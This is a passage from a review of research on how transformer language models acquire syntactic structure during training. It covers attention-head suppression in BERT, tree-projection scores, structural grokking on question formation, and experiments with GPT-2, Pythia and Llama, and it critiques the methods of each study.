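Suppressing the heads briefly did no harm. When the penalty was on for only 3,000 steps, the heads formed earlier and more strongly than usual, and BERT had a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps. This advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition, arguing that the syntactic heads normally crowd out a useful strategy of associating words over longer stretches of text, with less attention to nearby words. With the penalty on, the loss started to fall steeply at around 6,000 steps, well before the heads normally form, and BERT seemed to be learning this other strategy. Lifting the penalty during this steep fall gave the worst models. Lifting it later prevented the usual jump in the head score but did only limited damage, so a sudden jump doesn't seem essential for reasonable performance.

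More syntactic attention isn't necessarily better, either. Promoting the heads made word prediction much worse and had little effect on BLiMP. Perhaps the 25 BERT models showed no correlation because BERT needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention and they all had enough.

It is also unclear exactly what the penalty suppressed. Many linked words are neighbours, so penalising attention between linked words partly penalises attention to neighbours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be something closely associated with the heads. A useful control would penalise attention between unlinked words that are equally far apart. Another problem is that γ depends only on the largest weight, so ten heads that each put a weight of 0.1 on a link could carry a lot of information between the words while incurring little penalty.

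### Measuring how tree-like a computation is

*Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure of whether a model builds phrases out of smaller phrases, which attention between two linked words doesn't show. If a network works strictly from the bottom up, its vector for "old keys" depends only on those two words until the network combines the phrase with something else.

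They therefore compute two vectors for each stretch of words p. The first, v, is the sum of the final vectors of its words when the model can see the whole sentence. For the second, ṽ, they block attention to the words outside p from a chosen layer onwards. The distance between the two is

d(p) = 1 − cos(v, ṽ),

which is small if the surrounding words hardly matter. For each possible way of dividing the sentence into nested phrases, they add up the distances of all the phrases, then look for the division with the smallest total. The model's tree score is the average total for random trees minus the total for the best tree.

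"Old keys rust" has only two possible trees if every phrase has two parts. With invented distances:

| Tree | Phrase that differs | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| ((old keys) rust) | old keys | 0.1 |
| (old (keys rust)) | keys rust | 0.5 |

Single words and the whole sentence contribute the same to both trees. The first tree is better and the average is 0.3, so the tree score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Without the subtraction, a model that ignored context completely would look perfectly tree-like, because its distance would be zero for every phrase.

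The method trains no probe and in principle doesn't need labelled trees, but the researchers used them to choose the layer where the blocking starts. The trees the method finds therefore aren't entirely independent of linguists' conventions.

They applied it to small transformers that turn English sentences into logical formulas, carry out nested operations on lists, or translate questions about US geography into database queries. Seven of the eight models became more tree-like during training, and on the first two tasks their trees also moved closer to the correct ones. An ordinary supervised probe, which measures how readable the correct tree is, did not detect most of this development. Its accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 steps on the sentences and 50,000 on the lists, while the models' computation was still becoming more tree-like and their own trees were still improving.

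Models with higher tree scores also did better on unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. On two of the tasks, tree scores predicted this performance better than accuracy on familiar examples did. But the comparison pools snapshots from the same training runs, and tree scores and performance both tend to rise with training, so they could be correlated without one causing the other.

The results differed for models trained on these small datasets to predict hidden words, as BERT is. At most three of five models became more tree-like, and none moved towards the correct trees.

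### Learning the right rule long after fitting the data

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, studied tasks in which a rule about word order and a rule about sentence structure both fit the training data. One task is to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary such as "does" to the front. A model could move the first auxiliary in the sentence or the one that belongs to the main verb:

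| Statement | Moving the first auxiliary | Moving the main auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | The same |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

All the training questions were like the first row, and the generalisation test used sentences like the second. A model that always moves the first auxiliary would score 100% on sentences like those in training and 0% on this test.

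Earlier studies concluded that transformers fail such tests, but they ended training once accuracy on familiar sentences stopped improving. When Murty and colleagues trained past that point, average accuracy on the new sentences rose from below 40% to about 80% or more, and several runs were almost perfect. Longer training also improved generalisation when models had to put past-tense verbs into the present and when they had to close brackets in strings with unfamiliar nesting patterns. The researchers call this structural grokking, after "grokking", the term for sudden generalisation long after a network has fitted its training data.

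Models of medium depth succeeded most often and had the highest tree scores. The size of the weights and how concentrated the attention was, which researchers had also linked to generalisation, did not distinguish these models from shallower or deeper ones.

The models that failed to generalise by structure also had trees close to the correct ones. Finding the right tree in a model therefore didn't predict whether it would generalise this way, but how closely its computation followed a tree did, at least in a comparison of a few depths.

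### Two rules in the same network

To investigate what was happening during the long delay, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, looked for both rules inside one model. They froze its weights and gave each of its 48 attention heads a switch, then trained the switches to search for subsets of heads with particular behaviours. In one search, they used 100 examples from the generalisation test to look for heads that follow the structural rule. In another, they looked for heads that get familiar sentences right and the new ones wrong.

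After 15,000 steps, the full model got 30% of the new questions right. A subset of its heads that followed the structural rule got 100% right, while a subset that followed word order got 0% right but remained perfect on familiar sentences. The word-order subset was first detectable at about 6,000 steps and the structural subset at about 9,000, when the full model still got only 5% of new questions right. Both subsets usually remained detectable until the end of training, even as the full model's behaviour moved towards the structural rule.

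The controls make it unlikely that the search created the behaviour simply by trying so many combinations. The searches failed on networks with random weights. More importantly, the search for the word-order rule failed on a fully trained model whose training data included 10,000 examples that only the structural rule fits, even after the researchers tried 128 settings. When the training data instead included examples that only the word-order rule fits, the search for the structural subset failed.

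So the components for an ability can exist well before the ability shows, because other components outweigh them, much as unreliable components outweighed reliable ones in Rai and colleagues' study of brackets. This is another reason not to rely on timing to judge whether a model uses a structure. Structure found in a model that fails the test may be a by-product that the model never uses, or it may support the ability later in training, once other components no longer outweigh it.

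Models with only one head per layer are an exception. They averaged about 70% on the new questions, yet neither search found its subset in them.

### The sentences that tip the balance

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that the rule a model learns depends heavily on its training data. In half of the question task's examples, the model only has to copy a statement. These statements can have a clause inside the main one, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", but they don't show which auxiliary to move in a question. Qin and colleagues changed the copying examples and trained models on each version from 50 random starting points.

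None of the 50 runs without interrupted sentences learned the structural rule. When all the copied statements were interrupted sentences, the models strongly favoured that rule. Qin and colleagues think this is because a model can't predict the verbs in such sentences well without tracking which subject goes with which verb.

This fits another result from Ahuja and colleagues, who found that, of five ways of training, only predicting every word of both the statement and the question consistently led to the structural rule. A model trained to predict only the question never has to predict the verb forms in the statement.

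Sentence variety also mattered. With fewer than five distinct syntax trees among the copied statements, the models applied the structural rule only to patterns they had seen. With at least 50, they reliably learned to apply it generally. In between, accuracy on new questions rose and fell during training, while accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. In the experiments with mixed data, the runs that stabilised ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy on new questions. Qin and colleagues argue that models generalise late when different parts of the data favour different rules, because without this conflict a model learns one of the rules straight away.

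Even a score of 100% doesn't prove that a model computes a whole tree. The sentences come from a simple grammar with a vocabulary of 72 words, and a model could pass by recognising which auxiliary is inside a relative clause and moving the other one. That requires only one feature, like the one Ravfogel and colleagues edited in BERT.

### Questions and fronted objects with child-sized data

These small models learn from artificial sentences. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) instead followed a model with the smallest GPT-2's design as it trained on about 100 million words of speech, subtitles and simple text, roughly as many as an English-speaking child has encountered by age 12. They studied two constructions with a gap, questions ("What did the student read") and the much rarer fronted objects ("The book, the student read").

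At 19 points in training, they used distributed alignment search to learn an edit that makes the model treat a sentence without a gap as if it had one. The score is again the logarithm of the change in the odds:

| Training tokens | Score for questions | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 0.8 | about 2 times |
| 10 million | about 3 | about 20 times |
| 100 million | 10.6 | about 40,000 times |

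At 100 million tokens, an edit learned from fronted objects scored 7.8 on questions, and one learned from questions scored 6.2 on fronted objects. The two constructions therefore partly share a mechanism, but edits worked better within a construction than across constructions. They also worked better when both sentences were about people or both about things.

Children show signs of understanding such gaps at around 18 months, and 10 million words corresponds roughly to ages two to five. Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more data than children do, and that children probably have a built-in bias towards the right generalisations. The comparison is reasonable but indirect, because the model learns only from text and a small effect from an edit doesn't necessarily mean that the model fails to understand the sentence.

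The growth in the score is also hard to interpret precisely. Arora and colleagues found that distributed alignment search is good at forcing outputs, and edits can change the odds more simply because the model's predictions have become more confident. The transfer between constructions partly guards against the first problem but not the second. The study measures the effect of edits rather than grammatical accuracy, so it shows when the mechanism appeared but not whether the ability appeared at the same time.

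### Learning transformations and combining them

In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) asked when structural information appears and whether a model can use it in new ways. To find out when it appears, they averaged Pythia-410M's final vectors over each sentence and measured how far the average moved when they changed the sentence's structure, for example from active to passive. The distance grew throughout training and rose sharply around step 64,000.

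They call this a phase transition and connect it to better performance on reasoning tasks. That inference is weak, because the distance would also grow if all the vectors became longer, and the snapshots were spaced further apart later in training, which can make a gradual change look abrupt. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues found that models of the same size learn agreement early, so step 64,000 can't be when grammar in general appears.

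For the second question, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to transform sentences on request. It got 96.4% of single transformations exactly right. They then tested pairs of transformations, such as making a sentence passive and then turning it into a question:

| Task | Exactly right | At least 80% word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pair | 0% | 87.0% |
| Familiar pair, first result supplied | 82.7% | 84.6% |
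| New pair | 0% | 45.8% |
| New pair, first result supplied | 4.9% | 9.9% |

The word-overlap score is a weak measure of syntax because it ignores word order. "She can swim" and "Can she swim?" contain the same words, so a model could get a perfect score for a question without moving any words.

The 0% on familiar pairs suggests that the answer format was part of the problem, so the failure on new pairs is weaker evidence than it looks that the model can't recombine the structure it has learned. The 4.9% is more puzzling, because with the first result supplied, only one transformation remained, and the model could do single transformations almost perfectly. It may have had more trouble with the unfamiliar combined instruction than with the sentence's structure.
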